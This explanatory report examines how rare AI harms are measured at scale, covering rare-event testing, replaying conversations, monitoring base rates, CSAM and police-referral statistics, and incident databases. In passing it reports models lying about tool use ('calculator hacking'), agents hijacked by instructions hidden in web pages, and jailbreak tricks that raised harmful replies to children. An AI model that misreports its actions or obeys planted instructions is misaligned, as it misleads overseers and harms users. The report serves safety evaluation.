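For most of the misuse tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. However, a model could give the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which a later query produced the behaviour more than half the time but no test query had.

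The forecasts went at most about 1,000 times beyond the test sample. Going from 100,000 queries to one day of ChatGPT messages would be a further increase of about 26,000 times. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger numbers, but the straight-line trend may not hold outside the range anyone has checked. If it continued forever, then for almost any behaviour there would eventually be a query that produces it nearly every time. In one set of their experiments, the forecasts tended to overestimate the risk, and more so the further they reached.

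The experiments also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. In public use, attackers change their wording when a model refuses, and people find new uses for more capable models. The results are therefore good evidence that scale alone can reveal failures that a small test misses, but much weaker evidence of how many failures a real product will have.

### Measuring rare failures with fewer tests

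Forecasts of this kind depend on estimates of very small probabilities, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that better estimates could make the forecasts more precise. Several methods from 2026 are designed to produce such estimates without millions of samples.

Angell and colleagues create a deliberately unsafe version of a model, collect its harmful answers and correct for how much more likely it is than the original to give each one. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as one-thousandth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside researchers usually lack for the most widely used models.

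*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the original model but takes more samples from half-written answers that seem likely to end badly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, a tester might find the prompts that produce the longest tenth of answers, generate similar prompts, and then look for the longest tenth again. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. The method worked with as few as 200 tests, but those tests looked for excessively long or repetitive answers, not dangerous ones.

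Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts mathematically and state that the results don't estimate how common a behaviour is in real use. These methods can reduce the number of tests, but they can't show which questions the public will ask. Realistic examples of rare behaviour are also hard to produce for study. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method did better than simply collecting real examples and training the model to produce more of them.

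### Replaying real conversations

A developer with millions of past conversations can test a new model on what people ask in practice. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last answer from each and had a new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations with it and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in the test.

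The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the main tests excluded business accounts and API traffic. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final predictions after its release but before looking at the results.

Replaying was much better than difficult test prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the two methods could be compared and the real rate changed by at least half, replaying was right in 12 and the test prompts in 7. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

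The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replaying did better for 8 of the 11 problems whose rates changed by at least half, so it may be most useful for warning of changes. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

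Replaying conversations also can't reliably find the rarest failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen about 13,000 times a day at ChatGPT's 2025 traffic. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of including it.

Finding an unfamiliar kind of failure requires even more data, because one strange answer may not be enough to identify a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds of failure that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations.

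Outside researchers can try the same method with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were usually within about a factor of three of the real rates. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with agents as for the others. Old chat records contain few examples of an AI system editing files or running programs, so they are of little use for predicting what agents will do.

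OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, a type of failure that never appeared in those tasks could still happen as often as once in 18,000 similar tasks.

### The base-rate problem

Monitoring after release can find failures and threats that testing missed, but the rarity of real threats creates another difficulty. Suppose a developer with 1.2 billion weekly users screens each user's activity once a week, and one user in a million is planning serious violence. The screening tool detects 99% of these 1,200 real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users.

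The tool finds about 1,190 of the real threats, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the almost 1.2 billion harmless users, which is about 1.2 million people. So only about one flag in 1,000 points to a real threat, even though the tool is right about 99.9% of users. This is called the base-rate problem because it arises from the low share of real threats among all users.

If a human reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, reviewing one week's flags takes about 200,000 hours. This work would need about 5,000 people, each spending a full 40-hour week reading flagged conversations.

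Nearly all of this work comes from harmless users. If there were no real threats, the developer would need almost the same number of reviewers, and if threats became ten times as common, the number of flags would rise by less than 1%. Growth in use can therefore create more work for reviewers without an increase in harm. With 100 million users and the same tool, about 417 reviewers would be enough.

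False flags also affect users, because strangers read the flagged conversations. If each week's false flags fell on users at random, about 5% of harmless users, or roughly 60 million people, would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the same crime novelists and history teachers might be flagged repeatedly, which would reduce the number of people affected but make monitoring more intrusive for those flagged.

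If the tool wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages rather than 0.1% of users, it would produce about 18 million false flags a week at the June 2025 volume, enough work for more than 75,000 reviewers.

### Screening in two stages

A developer can reduce the workload by having a slower, more accurate tool check every flag before a person sees it. The table below assumes this second tool keeps 95% of the real threats that reach it. The middle column assumes it also keeps 1% of the harmless cases, and the last column assumes 10%.

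| In one week | One stage | Two stages, 1% kept wrongly | Two stages, 10% kept wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats sent to reviewers | 1,188 | 1,129 | 1,129 |
| Harmless users sent to reviewers | 1.2 million | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| Real threats missed | 12 | 71 | 71 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.1% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 5,005 | 55 | 505 |

In the best case, the second stage cuts the number of reviewers by 99%, but the developer misses 71 real threats instead of 12. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how many flags the developer could review without the second stage. A developer that could not hire 5,000 reviewers might leave most of the original flags unread and miss far more than 71 threats.

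The 10% column may be more realistic. The harmless users who remain after the first stage are those whose messages most resemble threats, so they are likely to be hard for a second tool to classify too. If both tools look for the same violent words, the second adds little. The second tool might do better if it reads the whole conversation or compares it with the user's earlier behaviour.

OpenAI has described a two-stage search for misbehaviour by ChatGPT itself. AI judges first look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then consider whether something ChatGPT did might have caused this. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain problems. That increase is useful for finding fairly common faults, but it is far smaller than in the example above, where real threats are about 1,000 times as common among users flagged by the first tool as among users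 in general. If the first stage only doubled the odds of finding a one-in-a-million threat, reviewers would still have to read about 500,000 conversations for each one they found.

### When harm does not grow in proportion to use

The calculations so far assume a constant rate of harm, but a single product's rate can change considerably within months, as Williams and colleagues found when they measured misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations.

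| Cases per 100,000 answers | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

The rate of hateful content more than tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The number of ChatGPT messages would have had to more than triple to raise the total as much. Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change between models, although OpenAI also adjusted ChatGPT's instructions during these periods.

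A faulty update can reach every user of a hosted model at almost the same time, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025. The resulting failures are not independent. A model that fails 2,627 times every day has about as many failures in a year as one that fails 959,000 times on a single day. A steady team of reviewers can handle the daily failures, but the sudden ones might overwhelm a team sized for the average, so they require a way to notice the fault quickly and withdraw the update.

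Harm from attackers could grow faster than use, even if attackers remain a fixed share of users, because they can copy one another. Suppose each million users have a 0.1% chance per week of discovering a way around a model's safeguards, and 50 people per million will copy any method that someone finds. With 100 million users, the chance of a discovery is about 10% and there are 5,000 possible copiers, so there are about 480 copied attacks a week on average. With twelve times as many users (1.2 billion), the chance is 70% and there are 60,000 possible copiers, so the average is about 42,000, almost ninety times as high.

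This effect weakens once a discovery is almost certain, because further growth then adds only people who copy it. It also depends on how quickly the developer blocks the method. Persistent attackers can raise the rate on their own, since someone with a one-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra partly account for this by measuring whether the model resists every attack in a series.

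People who start using AI later may also differ from early users. Suppose the first 100 million users cause two harmful events per million people each week, partly because they like to test the model's limits. If the next 1.1 billion mostly want recipes and help with letters, they might cause only 0.5 per million. The weekly total would then rise from 200 to 750, rather than to the 2,400 expected if they caused harm at the same rate as early users. But if the later users include more children or people in crisis, their rate might be three per million, and the total would rise to 3,500.

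Wider use can also help developers find and fix problems. With a million messages a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day. If users report 1% of such failures, the developer will wait an average of 100 days for the first report. With 2,627 million messages a day, the developer will receive about 26 reports on the first day. A popular product may therefore have more failures at first but fewer later, if the developer reads the reports and fixes the problems.

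Fixes to a hosted model reach all its users, just as faults do. To keep the number of harmful events constant while use grows twelvefold, a developer would have to cut the rate of harmful events per use by about 92%. The rate of help with non-violent wrongdoing fell by 63% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which would offset growth of about 2.7 times. Attackers can also take control of agents by hiding instructions in web pages and other outside material. In OpenAI's tests of this attack, the failure rate fell further, from 3.77% to 0.21%, between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If real attacks resembled those tests, this eighteenfold reduction would more than offset a twelvefold increase in use. However, a safer new model would not protect people who run an older open-weight model on their own computers, because a developer can't force them to install the new one.

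## What developers' own records show about harm in consumer use

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. The company also publishes figures on the cases its staff handle, including how often it reports child sexual abuse material and how often governments ask for users' data. It recently began to mention its referrals to the police.

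### Estimates of mental distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress. The last column below applies them to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently announced, as Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
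|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones.

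To make these estimates, OpenAI consulted outside clinicians and wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and how ChatGPT should respond. A detection system then flagged conversations that seemed to show those signs. A user is counted after a single flagged conversation in a week, which helps explain why the shares of users are higher than the shares of messages.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on estimates of anything this rare. For example, a system might correctly flag 800,000 suicidal users in a week, miss another 800,000, and wrongly flag 400,000 people who aren't suicidal, such as nurses asking about patients. It would count 1.2 million people when the true number was 1.6 million. Those false positives would amount to only about one in 2,000 of the users who aren't suicidal. If the system missed fewer people and wrongly flagged more,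 the true number could be well below 1.2 million. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it didn't publish either error rate with its estimates.

Clinicians may also disagree about who is in danger. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether ChatGPT's answers in such conversations were desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. That figure covers only the quality of answers, but judging from a few lines of text whether a person is in distress is probably not much easier.

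Applying the same rates to the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026 would give 1.8 million people with signs of suicidal intent and 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. This assumes that the additional 400 million users are as likely to show these signs as the earlier ones, and that the system detects the signs equally well in every language. If the newer users showed signs of suicidal intent at half the earlier rate, the total would be 1.5 million. At twice the rate, it would be 2.4 million. The rate among earlier users may have changed too. OpenAI expected its estimates to change as its definitions, methods and users changed, and warned that later figures might not be comparable.

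A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week. The low end would call for long-term support for a fairly small group, and the high end for brief help to a very large one.

None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused the distress. Someone who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. Raicu describes reporting by the journalist Kashmir Hill, who concluded that ChatGPT had led some vulnerable users to break with reality by playing along with their beliefs for days or weeks. Such cases suggest that a chatbot can contribute to a crisis, but Hill asked how widespread the problem was. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use the chatbot,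 or randomly assign users to different versions of it.

OpenAI can control ChatGPT's replies more directly. It estimates that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% compared with the August 2025 version. If the share of such conversations stayed the same, the number of these replies would fall by about 40% even with growth from 700 million users to 1.2 billion.

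OpenAI reported the size of the reduction but not the starting level. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, 0.05% of messages would be about 1.3 million a day. If the share of poor replies fell from 10% to 3.5%, about 46,000 a day would remain; if it fell from 1% to 0.35%, about 4,600 would. OpenAI also tested the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, where 91% of its replies met the standard, up from 77%. Because the test was deliberately difficult, the remaining 9% is not an estimate of failures in ordinary use.

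Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. His concern applies more to the 65% improvement in the subtitle of OpenAI's post than to the company's admission that more than a million people a week might be discussing suicide with its product.

The estimates coincided with more oversight, as OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. But newspapers had been covering such cases increasingly for months, so publicity may have prompted the new tests as much as the number of users did.

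### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of on their services. They send these reports to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Each case a company finds therefore creates work it must do, which makes this duty one of the most direct links between AI use and oversight. But the duty covers only material the company knows about, so a company that searches less thoroughly will have fewer reports to file.

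OpenAI reports uploads of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and requests for it, and bans the accounts involved. The 2024 figures below come from Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, the 2025 figures from OpenAI, and the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| January to June | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
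| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

OpenAI filed 79 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as in the first half of 2024. The number of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans rose only 5.8-fold between June 2024 and June 2025. If reports had grown at the same pace as messages, OpenAI would have filed about 5,500 in the first half of 2025, almost 70,000 fewer than it did.

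Part of the difference comes from how OpenAI grouped content into reports. If it had kept averaging 3.4 pieces of content per report, it would have filed about 21,700 reports in early 2025 for the same material. The 79-fold increase is therefore roughly the product of three factors: 5.8 times as many messages, 3.9 times as much reported content per message, and 3.5 times as many reports for a given amount of content. This breakdown is rough because the reports cover all of OpenAI's platforms over six months, while the message counts cover consumer plans in one week of June.

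New features could explain some of the fourfold rise in reported content per message. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload CSAM and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail, or who make the images part of a sexual role-play. Neither is possible in a chatbot that accepts only text. As more people can upload images, the number of offences can rise even if the number of users stays the same.

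Better detection could also explain some of it. OpenAI uses hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and a classifier that can recognise images nobody has catalogued. The company doesn't divide its totals by detection method or by whether the user uploaded an image, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. The total number of images users upload would also help, because it would show whether abuse had become more common among uploads or people were uploading more images overall.

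The increase from 2025 to 2026 was much closer to user growth. Reports rose by 69% between reporting periods 12 months apart. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 70% in the 14 months from July 2025 to September 2026, which is about 59% over 12 months if growth was steady. OpenAI also launched its video app Sora in September 2025, so the 2026 total may include reports from a source that did not exist a year earlier. Even so, the second increase fits the idea that harm grows with use far better than the first does.

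Anthropic's records give a clearer example of the effect of detection. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024 and 613 in the first half of 2025, when it described using hash matching to find known material (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half of 2025 it reported 5,005, and its listed methods now included classifiers as well as hash matching (Anthropic, 2026). User growth alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold rise in six months. The classifiers probably found material that Anthropic had been missing, though it may also have received more uploads.

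A better tool can also reduce the workload. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a new classifier that OpenAI expects to flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones.

Other changes that OpenAI announced at the same time will make later totals harder to compare with earlier ones. ChatGPT will interrupt users who look for abusive material, warn them of the consequences and pause their access for 24 hours. The number of cases could fall if this discourages some people from trying again. OpenAI has also joined a programme in which companies share information about suspected abusers, which could help it find more cases.

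### How a rising count can mislead

Observers can badly misread such reports, as they did with the figures for the whole AI industry. NCMEC received 67,000 reports with a link to generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. *The New York Times* presented the increase as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. But according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, 380,000 of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, and none of those involved AI-generated material.

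Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for known abuse images. It deliberately set its matching tool to flag too much rather than too little, and acknowledged a high percentage of false positives. The resulting reports to NCMEC did not reflect how many people used Amazon's AI. Pfefferkorn blames the confusion partly on NCMEC's form, which had a single checkbox for "Generative AI". A company might tick it for an image a model had made, a text request a model had refused, or an old photograph in a training set.

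The misunderstanding lasted about six months, and a press release for a US Senate bill cited the newspaper article as evidence that AI-generated abuse material had spread at an alarming rate. The bill was meant to keep such material out of AI models, which Amazon was trying to do when it found the images. A count can therefore create political pressure even when people misunderstand what it measures.

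NCMEC has since published a breakdown for all of 2025, when Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-linked reports. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts the remainder at more than 400,000, up from 4,700 in 2023. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes more than 7,000 of these remaining reports to users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, more than 30,000 to attempts to generate it with uploaded images and text prompts, and more than 145,000 to people who used AI tools to alter abuse files. Another 133,000, about a third of the remainder, had too little information to show how AI was involved.

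Changes in the law can also increase the number of reports, which researchers could mistake for an increase in harm. In 2024 the United States began to require online platforms to report child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. Platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and about twelve times as many, 105,877, in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the new law and considers the later number more realistic.

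### Government requests for user data

Governments also ask developers for information about particular users. A non-content request, such as a subpoena, covers details like a name, an email address or payment records. A content request, such as a search warrant, covers what the user typed and what the model wrote back. In an emergency, a company may hand over data if it believes this is needed to prevent death or serious injury. The 2025 figures below come from separate reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 2026 figures come from OpenAI's transparency page.

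| Type of request | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Content | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 | 0 |

OpenAI received 794 requests in one half-year, about 2.6 times the 309 it received in the previous one. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by only about 50% in the eleven months after October 2025, so user growth can't explain most of the increase. One likely reason is that more investigators have realised that chat records exist and can help them. A detective in a fraud case may ask for a suspect's conversations, just as he would ask for a search history, even if ChatGPT played no part in the fraud. The number of requests is therefore better evidence of police interest than of harm from AI, and two half-years are too few to establish a trend.

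Not every request leads to disclosure. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI provided data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and 146 of the 224 non-content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. The 146 non-content disclosures covered 307 accounts, so one request can concern several people.

These totals leave out US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 of them in the second half of 2025, and the top of that range is almost as large as all the other requests combined.

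OpenAI received about 14 times as many content and non-content requests as Anthropic. ChatGPT may have had between 21 and 86 times as many weekly users as Claude in 2026, so Anthropic could have received more requests per user. But Anthropic received only 22 requests, so a single large investigation could change the comparison. Anthropic also encourages government agencies to request data directly from its customers where possible, which could lower its count.

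### Referrals to the police

OpenAI calls it a referral when it contacts the police on its own initiative. The company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, about 15 a week, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is roughly one referral over the three months for every six million weekly users.

OpenAI gave no total for any earlier quarter, so this figure can't show whether referrals are increasing. The company also gave no breakdown by country or type of threat and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or were mistaken. A low number might mean that few users plan violence, that OpenAI's tools miss many who do, or that the company sets a high threshold for contacting the police. OpenAI changed its criteria after the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, so even a complete series of quarterly totals would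 partly reflect the company's decisions.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT for about two months to discuss killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies.

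The dates imply that police arrested the farmer around 20 June. The referral must therefore have come before the third quarter began, so the case illustrates how referrals work but is not one of the 200 that OpenAI was describing. ChatGPT's replies are also missing, and the man's messages might look very different in context if ChatGPT had treated the conversation as fiction.

### The Community Safety Report

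OpenAI has promised to publish more about these cases in a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will describe how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence and similar dangers, and include anonymised examples, policy changes and data on how well the safeguards work.

OpenAI hasn't specified which data it will include. It hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of accounts it bans or the error rate of the system that estimates whether a user is under 18. If the first issue contains only a six-month referral total, readers will need earlier totals to calculate a trend. Consistent definitions from one issue to the next would probably be more useful than a longer list of numbers.

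Safeguards may change what the report counts. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation if a user became fixated on hurting someone, and that the company might pause the account after several such conversations (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Some angry users may calm down when the chat ends, which would prevent harm, while others may continue on another company's chatbot. Both outcomes could reduce OpenAI's referrals, so a fall in the total would not show whether people were safer.

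### Comparing developers

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, a total that isn't among the main figures on OpenAI's transparency page. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. Between the first two periods, bans fell by 37%, while the amount of content Anthropic reported to NCMEC rose by 46%. The two figures can move in opposite directions because they count different kinds of cases. Anthropic may ban an account because of a dangerous request, but also because it was opened in a country where the company doesn't offer its services.

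Appeals give some idea of how often a company bans users by mistake. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3% of those appealed. This isn't a reliable error rate for all bans, because Anthropic decides the appeals itself and received only about one for every 28 bans. People who broke the rules on purpose may be less likely to appeal than people who did nothing wrong, though some innocent users may open an account with another company instead of appealing.

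Anthropic has a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, but the Transparency Hub page that links to it has no estimate of how many users need it. Even an published estimate would be difficult to compare with OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, because one company might count users who mention past suicidal thoughts while the other counts only those with a current plan.

Google publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC but not the share that relates to AI, according to Ars Technica. Its other services store and transmit huge numbers of photos, so researchers can learn almost nothing about its chatbot from a company-wide total. Meta's reports have the same problem, since most of its users come for Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp rather than for AI. To compare these companies with OpenAI, researchers would need separate figures for their AI products.

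NCMEC lists xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, among twelve companies that each sent at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the information needed to locate the offence in more than half of them. Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with AI characters, is also on the list. Without a location, NCMEC can't pass a case to the right local police force, so a company could file many reports and still do little to help a child. NCMEC saw significant improvements from xAI in early 2026.

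NCMEC's criticism of several technology companies led Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, to write to them about the lack of usable data in their reports (The Washington Times, 2026). A company could improve what its reports contain whether or not its number of users is growing.

### Missed cases and effectiveness

A company's records contain only the cases it found, so outsiders need another way to estimate how many it missed. One method is to stage conversations and check the replies. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, posed as children in conversations with ChatGPT and classed 41% of the replies as harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The share rose to 82% when the group used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. In one conversation, ChatGPT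 wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old.

The group also tested OpenAI's promise to notify parents when a child appears to be in crisis, and found that the alerts almost never arrived. OpenAI could publish the number of alerts it sends, but that total wouldn't include the cases it missed. The testers could estimate the share of missed cases because they knew how many of their simulated children were in crisis.

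Their results don't show how often ChatGPT harms real children. The researchers chose subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, which make up a small part of what children ask about, and the group itself decided which replies were harmful. The group also has an interest in the outcome, because it campaigns for stricter rules and its earlier research supports Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. The 41% figure is better evidence that the safeguards can fail than of how often they fail in ordinary use.

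An independent audit of randomly chosen conversations could give a better estimate. Suppose clinicians reviewed a week of conversations from 100,000 users, whether or not OpenAI's system had flagged them. If 0.15% showed signs of suicidal intent, the reviewers would find about 150 people, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.13% and 0.17%, assuming they judged the conversations correctly. If OpenAI's system had flagged 90 of those 150, it would be missing about 40% of the people it was designed to find.

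The same audit would be of little use for finding people who plan violence. If one user in a million were planning a serious attack, a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none. The audit would also require strangers to read the private conversations of 100,000 people, nearly all of whom had done nothing to attract attention. Auditors could intrude less by using software to remove names and select only messages about distress, but that filter might miss some of the same people that OpenAI's own system misses.

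## Incident databases, press counts and opinion polls

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm from AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The database covers many companies and kinds of AI, including self-driving cars and facial recognition, unlike a developer's own records.

### How the databases decide what to count

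Members of the public submit news stories to the AI Incident Database, and editors combine stories about the same event into one entry (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The editors also search for cases themselves.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor's software identifies incidents and hazards in news articles. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Around 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and if most articles about an event share a label that differs from the event's, the event takes their label. Finally, the software merges duplicates,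 which leaves about ten incidents or hazards a day.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* recorded an average of 92 incidents and hazards a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025. The 2025 rate is almost 3,900 a year, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total. Part of the gap comes from hazards, which the OECD defines broadly enough to include warnings and forecasts. Of 17 entries dated 26 and 27 November 2026, ten were hazards, including a speech by the Pope about military AI and a bank's forecast of job losses. The monitor's software classed job cuts at the German company SAP as an incident, although SAP was only considering them.

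In November 2024, the OECD began classifying entries with language models instead of an older kind of machine learning. It is reclassifying earlier entries the same way, but until it finishes, some of the increase since 2022 could come from the change in method.

Neither database measures how many people AI has harmed. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. The OECD's monitor has a single entry for more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea. A fault in a popular product could therefore harm ten times as many people as before and still add only one entry.

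### Incidents relative to use

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Booth reports that it had grown by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which implies about 155 incidents in 2023. The table compares this growth with four measures of use. The two American measures come from NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which covers only seven months of 2025, so the table extrapolates them to a full year at the same pace.

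| Measure of use | Growth in use | Growth in incidents | Incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer messages, June 2024 to June 2025 | 5.8 times | 1.55 times | Down 73% |
| ChatGPT weekly users, 2023 to October 2025 | 8 times | 2.3 times | Down 71% |
| US adults using AI daily in personal life, 2025 | 2.0 times a year | 1.55 times | Down 22% |
| US adults using AI at all in personal life, 2025 | 1.5 times a year | 1.55 times | About the same |

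Recorded incidents grew more slowly than most of these measures of use, and much more slowly than the number of messages, but about as fast as the number of Americans who use AI at all. None of the four measures is an ideal denominator, since the incidents come from many countries and often don't involve ChatGPT or any other chatbot.

The OECD's count grew by about 52% a year between 2022 and 2025, almost the same rate as the AI Incident Database's. It kept rising and reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

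### Why recorded incidents grew more slowly

The most encouraging explanation is that each use of AI has become less dangerous. Developers' records give this some support, since ChatGPT became less likely to help with wrongdoing between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. But OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse material grew at least as fast as its user numbers between 2025 and 2026. People may also be sending more harmless messages, which would lower the number of incidents per message without making anyone safer.

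Harmful events are certainly undercounted, but undercounting can explain slower growth only if it has worsened. If journalists had always reported one harmful event in 1,000, their reports would have grown as fast as the number of harmful events. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that closer media scrutiny accounts for part of the rise in incidents. If so, undercounting may have become less severe, and the true rate of harm per use could have fallen further than the table indicates.

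Journalists may also have become less likely to report repeated kinds of failure. A newspaper might give a page to the first lawyer who cites a court case that a chatbot invented and nothing to the hundredth. But journalists still report some familiar failures. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added several cases of lawyers who had submitted false citations. Courts had punished many of those lawyers, which made the stories easier to find and confirm.

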